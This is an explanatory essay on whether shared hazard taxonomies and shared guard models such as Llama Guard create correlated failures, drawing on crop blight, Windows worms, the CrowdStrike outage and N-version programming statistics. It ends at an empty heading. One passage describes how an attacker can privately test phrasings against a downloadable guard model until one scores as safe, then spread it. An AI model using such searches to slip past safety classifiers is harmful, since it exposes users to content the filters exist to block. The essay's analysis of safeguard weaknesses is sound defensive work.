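# Shared hazard categories and shared safety classifiers: the risk of monoculture in AI safeguards

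## Hazard categories, guard models and the monoculture argument

Companies that offer AI chat systems usually test the main language model before release, train it to refuse certain requests, and filter messages while people use the product. Much of this safeguarding relies on hazard taxonomies and guard models. A hazard taxonomy is a list of defined categories of harmful content, such as violent crime or self-harm, that developers use for testing, training or filtering. A guard model is a classifier, usually itself a language model, that reads a prompt or response and labels it safe or unsafe under a written policy.

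Many developers work from similar hazard taxonomies, and many use the same few guard models, which anyone can download. Sharing them makes results comparable and gives small companies filters they could not have built themselves. However, a weakness in a shared component may become a weakness in every product that uses it. This concern is called monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

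### What a hazard taxonomy contains

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hazards from harms. A harm is the damage or loss that people suffer, and a hazard is a "source or situation with a potential for harm". If a chatbot explains how to poison someone, the explanation is the hazard and any resulting poisoning is the harm. A taxonomy sorts hazards into categories, so that testers can say where a system does badly and developers can use the same names for the same hazards.

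A hazard category's name alone does little to determine what counts as a violation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guard model, pairs its list of categories with guidelines that define violations in each one. Under the suicide guideline, when a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that lacks links to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. Another developer could keep the category, drop that rule, and label the same reply safe.

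The lists of categories also differ. The original Llama Guard had six categories. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a guard model from Alibaba, includes a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses a three-level taxonomy with 996 labels.

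### One message through a chat product

Inan and colleagues illustrate this check with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. Before the question reaches the main model, the product's software puts it into a longer prompt for the guard model. That prompt contains an instruction to judge the user's message, the numbered categories with their descriptions, the conversation so far, and the required format for the verdict. The guard model outputs the single word "safe" because the question breaks no rule on the list.

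The software then passes the question to the main model, which in this example answers that the user should go to the zoo and steal one. The software builds a second text for the guard model, with the instruction changed to assess the assistant's message. It keeps the user's question because, as Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains, the question provides important context for the evaluation. This time the guard model outputs "unsafe" and, on a second line, "O3", the code for criminal planning.

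The deployer, not the guard model, decides what happens next. The deployer is the organisation that offers the system to users and chooses its safeguards. Its software might replace the answer with a refusal, log the exchange, or send it to a human reviewer.

Later versions of Llama Guard keep this format. NVIDIA, which offers Llama Guard 4 on its developer site, shows a sample prompt asking how to make a bomb. The output is "unsafe" followed by "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons.

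Deployers can check prompts, answers or both. Checking the prompt catches an unsafe request before the main model has produced anything, while checking the answer lets the main model try to handle the request well and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts reduced violations more than filtering answers did, but also increased refusals more. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that reads only prompts. One version of Qwen3Guard judges an answer piece by piece while the main model is still writing it, so the answer can be stopped before it is finished.

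### Misses, wrongful blocks and the threshold

The one-word verdict is based on a score, which for Llama Guard is the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first word of its output. The software treats anything that scores at or above a threshold as unsafe.

The guard can then go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful item that the classifier labels safe (a false negative), and a wrongful block is a harmless item that it labels unsafe (a false positive). According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, misses expose users to unsafe content, while wrongful blocks make the product less useful. Neither error is rare. In Meta's own English-language test of Llama Guard 4 as an answer filter, the model caught 69% of unsafe answers, missing nearly a third, and flagged 11% of safe ones.

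Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it miss fewer harmful requests but wrongly block more safe ones. The best recent figures for this tradeoff come from *Iris Content Guard* (2026), in which Ovalle, Proud and colleagues built a classifier for reviewing logged conversations and tested it on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of the safe requests, the classifier caught 1,162 harmful ones and missed 317. Raising that limit to 10% reduced the misses to 169 but added roughly 86 false flags.

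This trade-off looks good because nearly half of the test set is harmful, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. If a product received a million requests, a thousand of them harmful, and the same rates applied, the looser limit would prevent 100 misses and add about 50,000 wrongful blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the misses are, so a deployer might accept the extra blocks to stop nerve-gas recipes but not to stop rude jokes.

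Qwen3Guard's labels give deployers a coarse version of the choice. It has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, which a deployer can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, strict mode flagged 29.3% of safe requests and loose mode 5.9%. Their published accuracy scores imply that strict mode caught about 86% of harmful requests and loose mode only about half.

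The threshold often stays at 0.5 out of custom. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) varied it for Llama Guard 3 and for ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, and measured F1, a score that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. A deployer who keeps the default may be missing more harmful items than necessary.

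Changing the threshold doesn't change how a classifier ranks its inputs. If two deployers run the same classifier on the same inputs at different thresholds, the more lenient one misses everything the stricter one misses. A harmful request that scores near zero gets past both, whereas two different classifiers could disagree about it.

### The argument in five premises

The academic debate about algorithmic monoculture began with hiring and lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that all adopt the same screening algorithm. They showed that the overall quality of decisions can fall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for each individual firm and nothing unexpected happens. Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to systems that share only components, such as training data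 or an underlying model. In this broader sense, a monoculture exists when many actors depend on the same component or on closely related ones.

There are sceptics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against settling the matter by "a quick analogy with agriculture" and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. (Raghavan is an author on both sides of this, which says something about how open the question is.)

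Applied to AI safeguards, the case against monoculture needs five premises:

1. Developers are converging on the same hazard categories.
2. Developers are converging on the same guard models, or on closely related ones.
3. Sharing makes safeguards fail on the same inputs.
4. Coinciding failures do more harm than scattered ones.
5. More diversity is attainable and would cost less than it saves.

The two claims about convergence concern adoption, so they can in principle be settled by counting. In 2023, Inan and colleagues wrote that "there is no one standard" for risk categories. But by the third version of Llama Guard, Meta had aligned its list with the categories of MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that writes AI benchmarks. The model description on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* catalogue page presents this as a deliberate attempt to drive adoption of industry standards,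 which suggests that convergence, where it happens, is partly intended.

Premise 3 is a causal claim, and wide adoption alone does not establish it. It concerns correlated failure, which means that models fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. Two guard models could derive from the same model and still fail on different sentences if their later training differed enough. Bommasani and colleagues call the general form of this claim the component-sharing hypothesis. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing an underlying model had mixed results that depended heavily on how developers had adapted it.

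Premise 4 needs support, even though it sounds obvious. If a hundred products each miss one harmful request in ten, the total number of misses is the same whether they all miss the same requests or each misses a different tenth. To argue that shared misses are worse, one has to identify systemic harm, meaning harm that arises because many safeguards fail together, beyond the sum of the separate failures. Such harm may occur when an attacker finds one phrasing that works and can then use it everywhere. Wrongful blocks could also cause it, as when every product turns away a person with a legitimate medical question.

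Hedden and Raghavan dispute the equivalent step in the hiring debate. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who ends up without a job but not how many people do. Their reply does not transfer directly to safeguards, because the number of harmful answers that get through is not fixed. It does show that anyone who objects that "everyone fails together" must explain who is worse off, and by how much.

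The last premise is that a feasible, low-cost alternative to monoculture exists. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose work Hedden and Raghavan discuss at length, objects to monoculture on this condition. Hedden and Raghavan grant that a variety of algorithms makes better use of information than a single one, provided the single one is no better than the others. That condition matters a good deal for guard models, because if the most popular guard is also the most accurate, a deployer who picks another for variety accepts more misses overall in return for sharing fewer of them with other deployers.

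The conclusion depends on premises 3, 4 and 5, plus at least one of the claims about convergence. Someone could accept everything up to premise 4 and still recommend the common guard because they think the alternatives are worse or too expensive.

### Shared vocabulary, shared classifier, shared supplier

"Monoculture" also runs together three kinds of sharing that can occur separately.

Developers share a vocabulary when they use the same hazard categories and definitions. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier and maps its seven categories onto the 12 hazard codes of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark for chat systems. Llama Guard 4 takes its categories from the MLCommons taxonomy. The two classifiers have nearly the same vocabulary, but they are different models and can make different mistakes.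 However, they are likely to share any gaps in the definitions, because neither classifier has a code for a kind of harm that no category covers.

Companies share a classifier when they run the same trained model. Llama Guard 3 is available through both Microsoft's catalogue and Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* service, so two companies that use different suppliers may believe they have chosen independently and still run the same classifier. Their hazard categories can differ because, according to Meta's documentation, deployers can replace the default categories with their own. Different categories may change some verdicts, but both products will still have the same gaps in what the model learned about a language or subject.

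A shared supplier is a company that many deployers depend on for access to their classifiers, whichever ones they use. NVIDIA is an example. Stepanov and Smechov list several guard models that it has released, including a series fine-tuned from Llama models and a newer model that can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. NVIDIA also hosts Llama Guard 4, which it neither owns nor developed. Two of its customers could therefore use different classifiers and lose both at once in an outage, without either classifier misjudging a message. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, points out that during an outage a product must either let everything through unchecked or block everything.

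Reducing reliance on a shared supplier can increase reliance on a shared classifier. Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard's weights partly so that people could avoid depending on paid services, each of which enforced a fixed policy. Organisations that run the weights in-house no longer depend on a supplier, but the release also makes it easier for thousands of them to run an identical classifier. A deployer that moves from Microsoft's copy of Llama Guard 3 to Cloudflare's is protected against an outage at Microsoft but, with the same settings, will still miss the same harmful messages.

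## Monoculture in crops and in software

People who worry about shared safeguards usually take their examples from farming or computer security. The details of those examples determine how much of the lesson applies to guard models.

### The maize blight of 1970

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease of maize, did little economic damage for years. Then an epidemic in 1970 and 1971 destroyed 15% of the crop. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at $1 billion at the time, or at least $6 billion in 2015 dollars.

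The trouble began with how companies made seed. Most US maize was hybrid, meaning that seed companies crossed two inbred lines to get a more productive plant. A maize plant has male flowers in the tassel at its top and female flowers in its ears, so it can pollinate itself unless somebody stops it. Companies used to send crews through the seed fields to pull the tassels off one of the two lines. Breeders found a cheaper way: a mother line that made no working pollen in the first place. This trait, Texas cytoplasmic male sterility, comes from a gene in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Plants inherit their mitochondria from the mother, so the gene passed into all the seed that came from such a line. (The father line carried other genes that made the farmer's plants fertile again.)

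*Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* describes the gene's product as a protein in the inner membrane of the mitochondria and notes that maize plants with this protein are both male-sterile and susceptible to certain fungal toxins. A new strain of the blight fungus, race T, exploited that weakness and attacked stalks and ears as well as leaves.

Plant scientists then looked for similar risks in the other major crops. The National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972) blamed the epidemic on "a quirk in the technology", a phrase that Doyle puts at the head of his chapter on the blight in *Altered Harvest* (1985). The report also shows that maize was far from the most uniform crop by number of varieties. In 1969, six inbred lines went into the hybrids on 71% of US maize land, while two varieties of peas covered 96% of pea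 land and nine varieties of peanut covered 95% of peanut land. Maize failed even so, and the blighted fields shared the cytoplasm, which breeders had put into many otherwise different varieties.

The National Research Council wrote in *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) that uniformity alone does not make a crop vulnerable, and that a varied population can still be at risk. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but nearly all were susceptible to one fungus, which virtually destroyed the species. The council calls such cases unusual. More often, similar varieties over a large area depend on the same resistance gene, and a pest that overcomes it can attack them all.

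There had been some warning. Researchers found race T in the Philippines in 1961, and Bruns dates its arrival in the Corn Belt to 1969. According to Doyle, a strange ear rot appeared on a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa as early as 1968, but scientists took it for a combination of two familiar diseases.

Even after the cause was clear, seed companies couldn't replace the seed immediately. They grow each spring's seed the summer before, so much of the stock for 1971 was already in the ground when the 1970 crop failed. Not all breeders elsewhere acted on the American example. South Africa's breeding programmes withdrew Texas cytoplasm only after an outbreak there in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*. Farmers can also be slow to switch when better seed exists. The National Research Council reports that a successful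 variety typically stays in wide use for about seven years, and that Indian farmers kept growing a wheat called Sonalika after experts had stopped recommending it because it was susceptible to rust.

### A field test of mixed planting

The blight alone is poor evidence for diversity, because nobody can say how a more varied maize crop would have done that summer. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu Youyong and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment in Yunnan, China, that compared varied and uniform crops.

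In 1998, farmers in five townships planted all their rice fields with mixtures of glutinous rice, which is prone to a fungal disease called rice blast, and more resistant hybrid rice. Farmers in ten townships did the same the following year. They planted one row of glutinous rice between groups of four rows of hybrid rice, and kept small control plots with a single variety. Blast was 94% less severe on the susceptible varieties in the mixtures than in the single-variety plots, and those varieties yielded 89% more.

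This is about as strong as field evidence gets, since it covered whole townships and had controls. ECHOcommunity, a network for people in agricultural development, describes its limits in a summary. Some of the extra yield may have come from the taller glutinous plants getting better light. Farmers could easily separate the two kinds of grain because they harvested by hand, which would be harder with machines. Some of the combinations the researchers tried didn't control the disease.

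The most important of these limits for guard models is that a mixture of rice varieties slows a blast epidemic only if some of them resist the disease. Similarly, using several guard models doesn't help against a harmful request that all of them miss.

### The argument against Windows

Computer scientists were using the word "monoculture" by the late 1990s. Geer writes in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that Stephanie Forrest probably used it first, at a conference in 1997. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which most later writers respond to, argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows endangered society. In 2002, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States.

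Geer and colleagues' central idea is cascade failure. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. If the computers differ, the worm needs a way into each kind. If nearly all of them run Windows, a flaw that lets it into the first will usually let it into the next. Backup computers that run the same system don't help, because they have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy, which protects against random faults, from diversity, which limits how far one attack can spread. They suggest that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

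Fixes can also spread slowly. Microsoft had issued 39 essential patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days, and few users could keep up. The patch that would have stopped the Slammer worm had been available for six months when the worm struck.

Much of the paper, though, criticizes Microsoft's business methods and the complexity of its code, and those criticisms would hold even if far fewer people used its software. The paper's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had also campaigned against Microsoft during its antitrust case, although it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

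The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) uses the term "monoculture penalty" for the part of a product's security risk that comes from its popularity. Attackers prefer common products because there are more victims, and infections of common products spread faster because the next computer is likely to be vulnerable too. Distinguishing these effects is useful because a technology can attract more attackers without making infections spread faster.

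### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, millions of Windows computers crashed with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike, a security company, had sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of intrusion. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of the program from February. That version included a new template for detection rules with 21 fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20 values. The company's tests missed the mismatch because their rules had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed to look up the missing value. The first several rules the company sent to customers had the same wildcard. On 19 July it sent a rule with no wildcard in field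 21, and the program tried to read the missing value, ran past the end of its data, and crashed Windows. A separate checking tool had approved the rule on the assumption that all 21 values would be present.

The faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It reached that many in so short a time partly because CrowdStrike had not released the rule in stages. The harm was far wider than that percentage suggests, because businesses that run critical services used Falcon. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) reports nearly 7,000 cancelled flights and failures at hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. (This is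 Barath Raghavan, not the Manish Raghavan who writes about hiring algorithms.) Layton cites an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses for Fortune 500 companies alone.

Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and kept working, so the diversity of operating systems limited the damage. Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the file. Many machines crashed again after restarting, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

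This is a closer precedent for guard models than the blight or the worms, because the component that failed was a safeguard that companies had installed. It presumably made them safer most of the time.

### What diversity stops and what it costs

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider replied to critics of monoculture that the conventional view "oversimplifies and misleads". They had run a workshop in 2007 for the US Air Force, which wanted nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. In the workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), Schneider and Birman asked what kind of mistake an attacker exploits.

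A monoculture helps against attacks that exploit configuration mistakes, because experts can design one careful configuration and lock it. In a varied network, there is a good chance that at least one machine is badly configured. Birman and Schneider believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind at the time, though they admitted that the workshop had no data to confirm this.

The usual warning is right about flaws in the software itself, because every identical copy has the same flaw. Even so, Birman and Schneider preferred automated diversity to buying different products. In automated diversity, a tool randomly rearranges each copy's internal layout without changing what the program does. Windows Vista already did this by varying where the operating system kept things in memory. An attack that depends on the exact layout will then usually crash the program instead of taking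 it over. That is an improvement, but it isn't guaranteed, and a crash is still a serious problem for an air force that needs its computers running. Randomizing the layout also makes software harder to debug.

Diversity can make a third kind of attack easier. Computers inside an organisation's network often trust one another, so an intruder who takes over one can use it to reach the rest. If the network contains many kinds of computer, the intruder has more kinds of flaw to look for and needs only one to get in. Birman and Schneider propose reducing the trust between machines.

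They also warn about standards, which they regard as a form of monoculture. If a standard contains a mistake, products from different companies that follow it correctly will all have the same mistake. Rearranging the code does not remove it. They still think the Air Force was wise to adopt standards, provided it looked for the weaknesses in advance.

The workshop listed the ordinary running costs of varied systems but left them out of its analysis. Administrators have more to manage, and staff need retraining when they change posts. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 critique of Microsoft (and is not the Schneider of the workshop), later gave these costs more weight. In his 2010 essay *Software Monoculture*, he argues that one system in expert hands is far safer than two in less expert ones. He also doubts that a little variety achieves much, since South American farmers grew hundreds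 of kinds of potato, while a company might manage two operating systems. On that view, the 50% cap that he and Geer had proposed would still let one attack disable half of a government's computers.

His point about expertise applies best to a single organisation running two systems. Some readers objected in comments on the essay that a country could have variety even if each company used only one system. Guard models could vary in the same way, with each deployer choosing one. Most of the cost would then come from building and maintaining several guards good enough to choose from.

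Sameness can even help with defence. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that identical copies of a program watch for flaws and attacks and alert one another. An alert from one copy is useful to the others because they have the same weakness. Deployers that use the same guard model could likewise share the misses they discover, if they were willing.

### Whether guard models meet the same conditions

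The maize blight and the CrowdStrike outage have four conditions in common:

- The victims shared a trait.
- Something arrived that matched it.
- Many important users were exposed.
- Replacement or repair was slow.

Hedden and Raghavan's warning against quick crop analogies is a good reason to check each condition separately for guard models.

Deployers who run the same copy of Llama Guard share its weaknesses. Guards from different companies are harder to judge, but they may also share a weakness, as many different maize hybrids did because they contained the same cytoplasm. A common base model (the general language model from which developers fine-tune a guard) or common training data might have this effect, but only measurement can establish whether such guards miss the same requests. Hazard categories are more like Birman and Schneider's standards, since different guards can reproduce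 the same gap in the category definitions.

The fungus acquired its match by mutation, but an attacker can search for a matching trigger deliberately. Anyone can download an open guard model and try different phrasings in private until one scores as safe. This search becomes more worthwhile as more products use the guard, which is the first half of the monoculture penalty. Ordinary users can supply triggers too, for instance by writing in a language that the training data barely covered.

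However, guard models make mistakes even without a special trigger. The missing value in Falcon did nothing for five months and then crashed millions of machines in one morning, whereas Llama Guard 4 was already missing many unsafe answers in Meta's own test. A shared failure among guards may therefore have no clear starting date, because it could consist of the same misses occurring every day in many products.

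Exposure depends on which products use a guard as well as how many. CrowdStrike's customers had under 1% of Windows machines, so a guard with a modest market share could still matter a great deal if it protected the most heavily used chat products. But differences between products that share a guard may limit exposure. Schneier points out that the Storm worm reached between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers with the same software had different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs. Chat products with the same guard also differ in their thresholds and main models, and the main model may still refuse a request that gets past the guard.

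The analogy with blights and worms does not extend to how failures spread, because a diseased plant or an infected computer can infect others, while a miss by one deployer's guard does not weaken another's. Using a mix of guards also brings only part of the benefit of mixed planting. Resistant rice can protect the susceptible rice beside it by slowing the disease, but a company with a weak guard isn't protected by a competitor's strong one.

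This difference is only partly reassuring, because a fault can reach many systems without spreading from one to another. In the CrowdStrike outage, each machine received the same faulty file from the same supplier. A company that hosts a guard model for many customers could send out a bad update in the same way. People can also spread an attack. Someone who finds a phrasing that gets past the guard can post it online, and others can paste it into every product that might use the same guard.

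The clearest advantage of guard models is that they are quick to replace. A deployer can load a different classifier without waiting for a growing season. A faulty guard doesn't normally stop the computer from starting, so going back to the previous version should restore service quickly. But people don't always make a quick change when they can. The patch against Slammer had been available for six months when the worm spread. Organisations that run their own copy of an open guard have to notice that a better version exists, test it and install it. Customers of a hosted guard can all get a fix at once, but a mistake can reach them just as fast. CrowdStrike responded to that problem by releasing new rules in stages and giving customers more control over when they receive them.

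The larger difficulty is detecting failures. Farmers could see rotting ears of maize, even if scientists misread the early cases, and airline staff could see blue screens. When a guard misses a harmful message, it labels the message safe and the product keeps working normally. The deployer may learn of the miss only if a person or another classifier reviews the conversation, and a review with the same guard will normally repeat the mistake. Wrongful blocks are easier to notice because users can complain about refusals. Deployers may therefore correct a shared guard's excessive blocking well before they discover the harmful messages it has missed.

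## What correlated failure is and how it is measured

Researchers can run two guard models on the same harmful inputs and count how many both miss. That count alone doesn't show whether the guards share a weakness, because two guards that each miss a tenth of harmful inputs will sometimes miss the same one by chance. Researchers also need to estimate how many both would miss if they shared no weakness. Much of the disagreement about monoculture in AI arises because researchers choose that estimate differently.

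### The correlation between two guards

Suppose that one guard misses a share p1 of harmful inputs and another misses a share p2. Their misses are independent if knowing that one guard missed an input gives no information about whether the other did. Both then miss a share p1·p2, which is 1% for two guards that each miss 10%. The general formula has a second term:

P(both miss) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

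Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two guards' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if the guards miss exactly the same inputs, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, which are √(p(1−p)) for a guard that misses with probability p. For two guards that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.5 would raise the joint misses from 1% to 5.5%.

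The correlation between two guards' failures can be well below 1 even when those failures overlap completely. If a strict deployer runs a classifier at a threshold where it misses 10% of harmful inputs, and a lenient deployer runs the same classifier at a threshold where it misses 30%, the lenient deployer misses everything the strict one misses. Yet ρ is only about 0.51, because the miss rates differ. Comparisons are easier to interpret when both guards miss about the same share of harmful inputs.

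Joint misses matter when a company runs several safeguards in a row, because a harmful message gets through only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

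The monoculture argument is mostly about separate companies that each run one guard. In that setting, a joint miss means two products share a weakness, but it doesn't let an extra message through either of them. The formula is the same in both settings, but the consequences differ.

### Why independent development does not give independent failure

Software engineers faced this problem long before guard models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. This was expected to be very reliable if the versions failed independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs written by completely isolated teams can still fail on the same inputs.

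Their argument applies to guards with little change. Imagine all the classifiers that developers might have built to enforce a given policy, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss a harmful input x. A plain request for a bomb recipe would have a low θ, while the same request hidden in an obscure metaphor might have a high one. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Pick two classifiers from this population independently. For one particular input x, the chance that both miss it is θ(x)·θ(x), or θ(x)².
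2. Average over all the harmful inputs that deployers receive. The chance that both miss a random input is E[θ²], where E stands for the average.
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. So P(both miss) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average miss rate, so the first term is what independence would predict. The second term can't be negative, and Eckhardt and Lee proved that it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Some harmful requests are surely harder to recognise than others, so we should expect independently built guards to miss the same ones more often than independence predicts.

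Correlated failure happens even without copying or shared parts. One guard's miss is evidence that the input is hard, and other guards are more likely to miss hard inputs too.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 10% of harmful inputs are hard, and that a typical guard misses 82% of these but only 2% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 10%. Two such guards, built independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² of the inputs, or 6.8%. This figure would be 1% if their misses were statistically independent, and 10% if both deployers used the same guard. For the two independently built guards, the formula above gives ρ = 0.64.

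So if the two deployers stopped sharing a guard and chose separate ones, about two-thirds of their joint misses would remain, even if the new guards had nothing in common except the difficulty of the task. The joint miss rate would fall from 10% to 1% only if the two guards' misses were independent.

The error can be much worse when hard inputs are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which no program fails on 99% of inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and both programs in a randomly chosen pair fail on 0.37%. Multiplying the individual failure rates as if they were independent would give about 0.003%, which is more than a hundred times too low.

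### One hundred deployers

To extend the same invented numbers to a whole market, suppose 100 deployers each run one guard with a miss rate of 10%, and all of them receive the same harmful input.

| Arrangement | Average number of deployers that miss | Standard deviation | Chance that at least half miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards with independent misses | 10 | 3 | practically zero |
| Separately built guards, some inputs hard | 10 | about 24 | about 10% |
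| One shared guard | 10 | 30 | 10% |

If 100 deployers miss inputs independently, nearly every input gets past a handful of them. If they share one guard, each input gets past all 100 or none. Separately built guards come closer to the shared-guard pattern than to independence, since a hard input gets past about 82 deployers and an easy one past about two.

The average is 10 in every row, so sharing changes how the failures cluster but not how many there are. Premise 4 is about whether clustering makes them more harmful.

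There is one large difference between the last two rows that the standard deviations hide. With a shared guard, one harmful input in ten gets past everybody. With separate guards, that would happen about once in four billion inputs, because on a typical hard input around 18 deployers still catch it. If those deployers warned the others, the misses would not have to last. Separate guards may thus be worth having for the sake of detection, even when they reduce joint misses only modestly. (This depends on the assumption that no input defeats every possible guard, which is true of the example but may not be true of the world.)

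### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population, so that what is hard for one team is hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They considered developers who deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

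P(both miss) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose each guard still misses 82% of a hard tenth and 2% of everything else, but the two hard tenths don't overlap. One guard might do badly on coded slang, for instance, and the other on long conversations. The two guards then both miss only 0.36% of inputs, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

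Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended the result from software to redundant hardware, where variation in operating conditions takes the place of variation in difficulty.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The only negative figure they mention comes from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they admit is rather contrived. The safer conclusion is that two methods with different weaknesses will usually fail together less often than two products of the same method, provided the methods are equally reliable on average.

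If method B is much worse than method A, a pair made with A and B can fail together more often than a pair made with A alone, even though B's weaknesses are different. A company that pairs the best available guard with a poor one for variety could end up with more joint misses than if it had paired two independently built guards of the better kind.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the theory soon afterwards in a famous experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program used radar data to determine whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on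 a million more tests and checked the results against those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Knight and Leveson's figures imply that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

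The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so attending the same university doesn't explain them.

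Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been harder than others, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. They also suggest that compilers and testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. The second possibility is worrying for guards because, if developers test against the same public benchmarks, they will tend to fix the misses that those benchmarks contain and leave the rest.

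Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. When they reported the experiment, Knight and Leveson had cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs and did not mean N-version programming should never be used.

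Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. In all the controlled experiments they knew of, several versions did better on average than one. Diversity therefore still helps on average when failures are correlated, but less than it would if they were independent.

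In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined 23 language models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

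Programs often shared failures even when they came from different coding tools. Ron and colleagues examined 158 pairs of programs that came from different tools and had each failed at least once. In 87 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it.

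This version of the experiment resembles the guard market more closely because the builders have overlapping training data. However, every test had a correct answer that a reference program could calculate, whereas deciding whether a message is harmful is often a matter of judgement.

### Language models that give the same wrong answers

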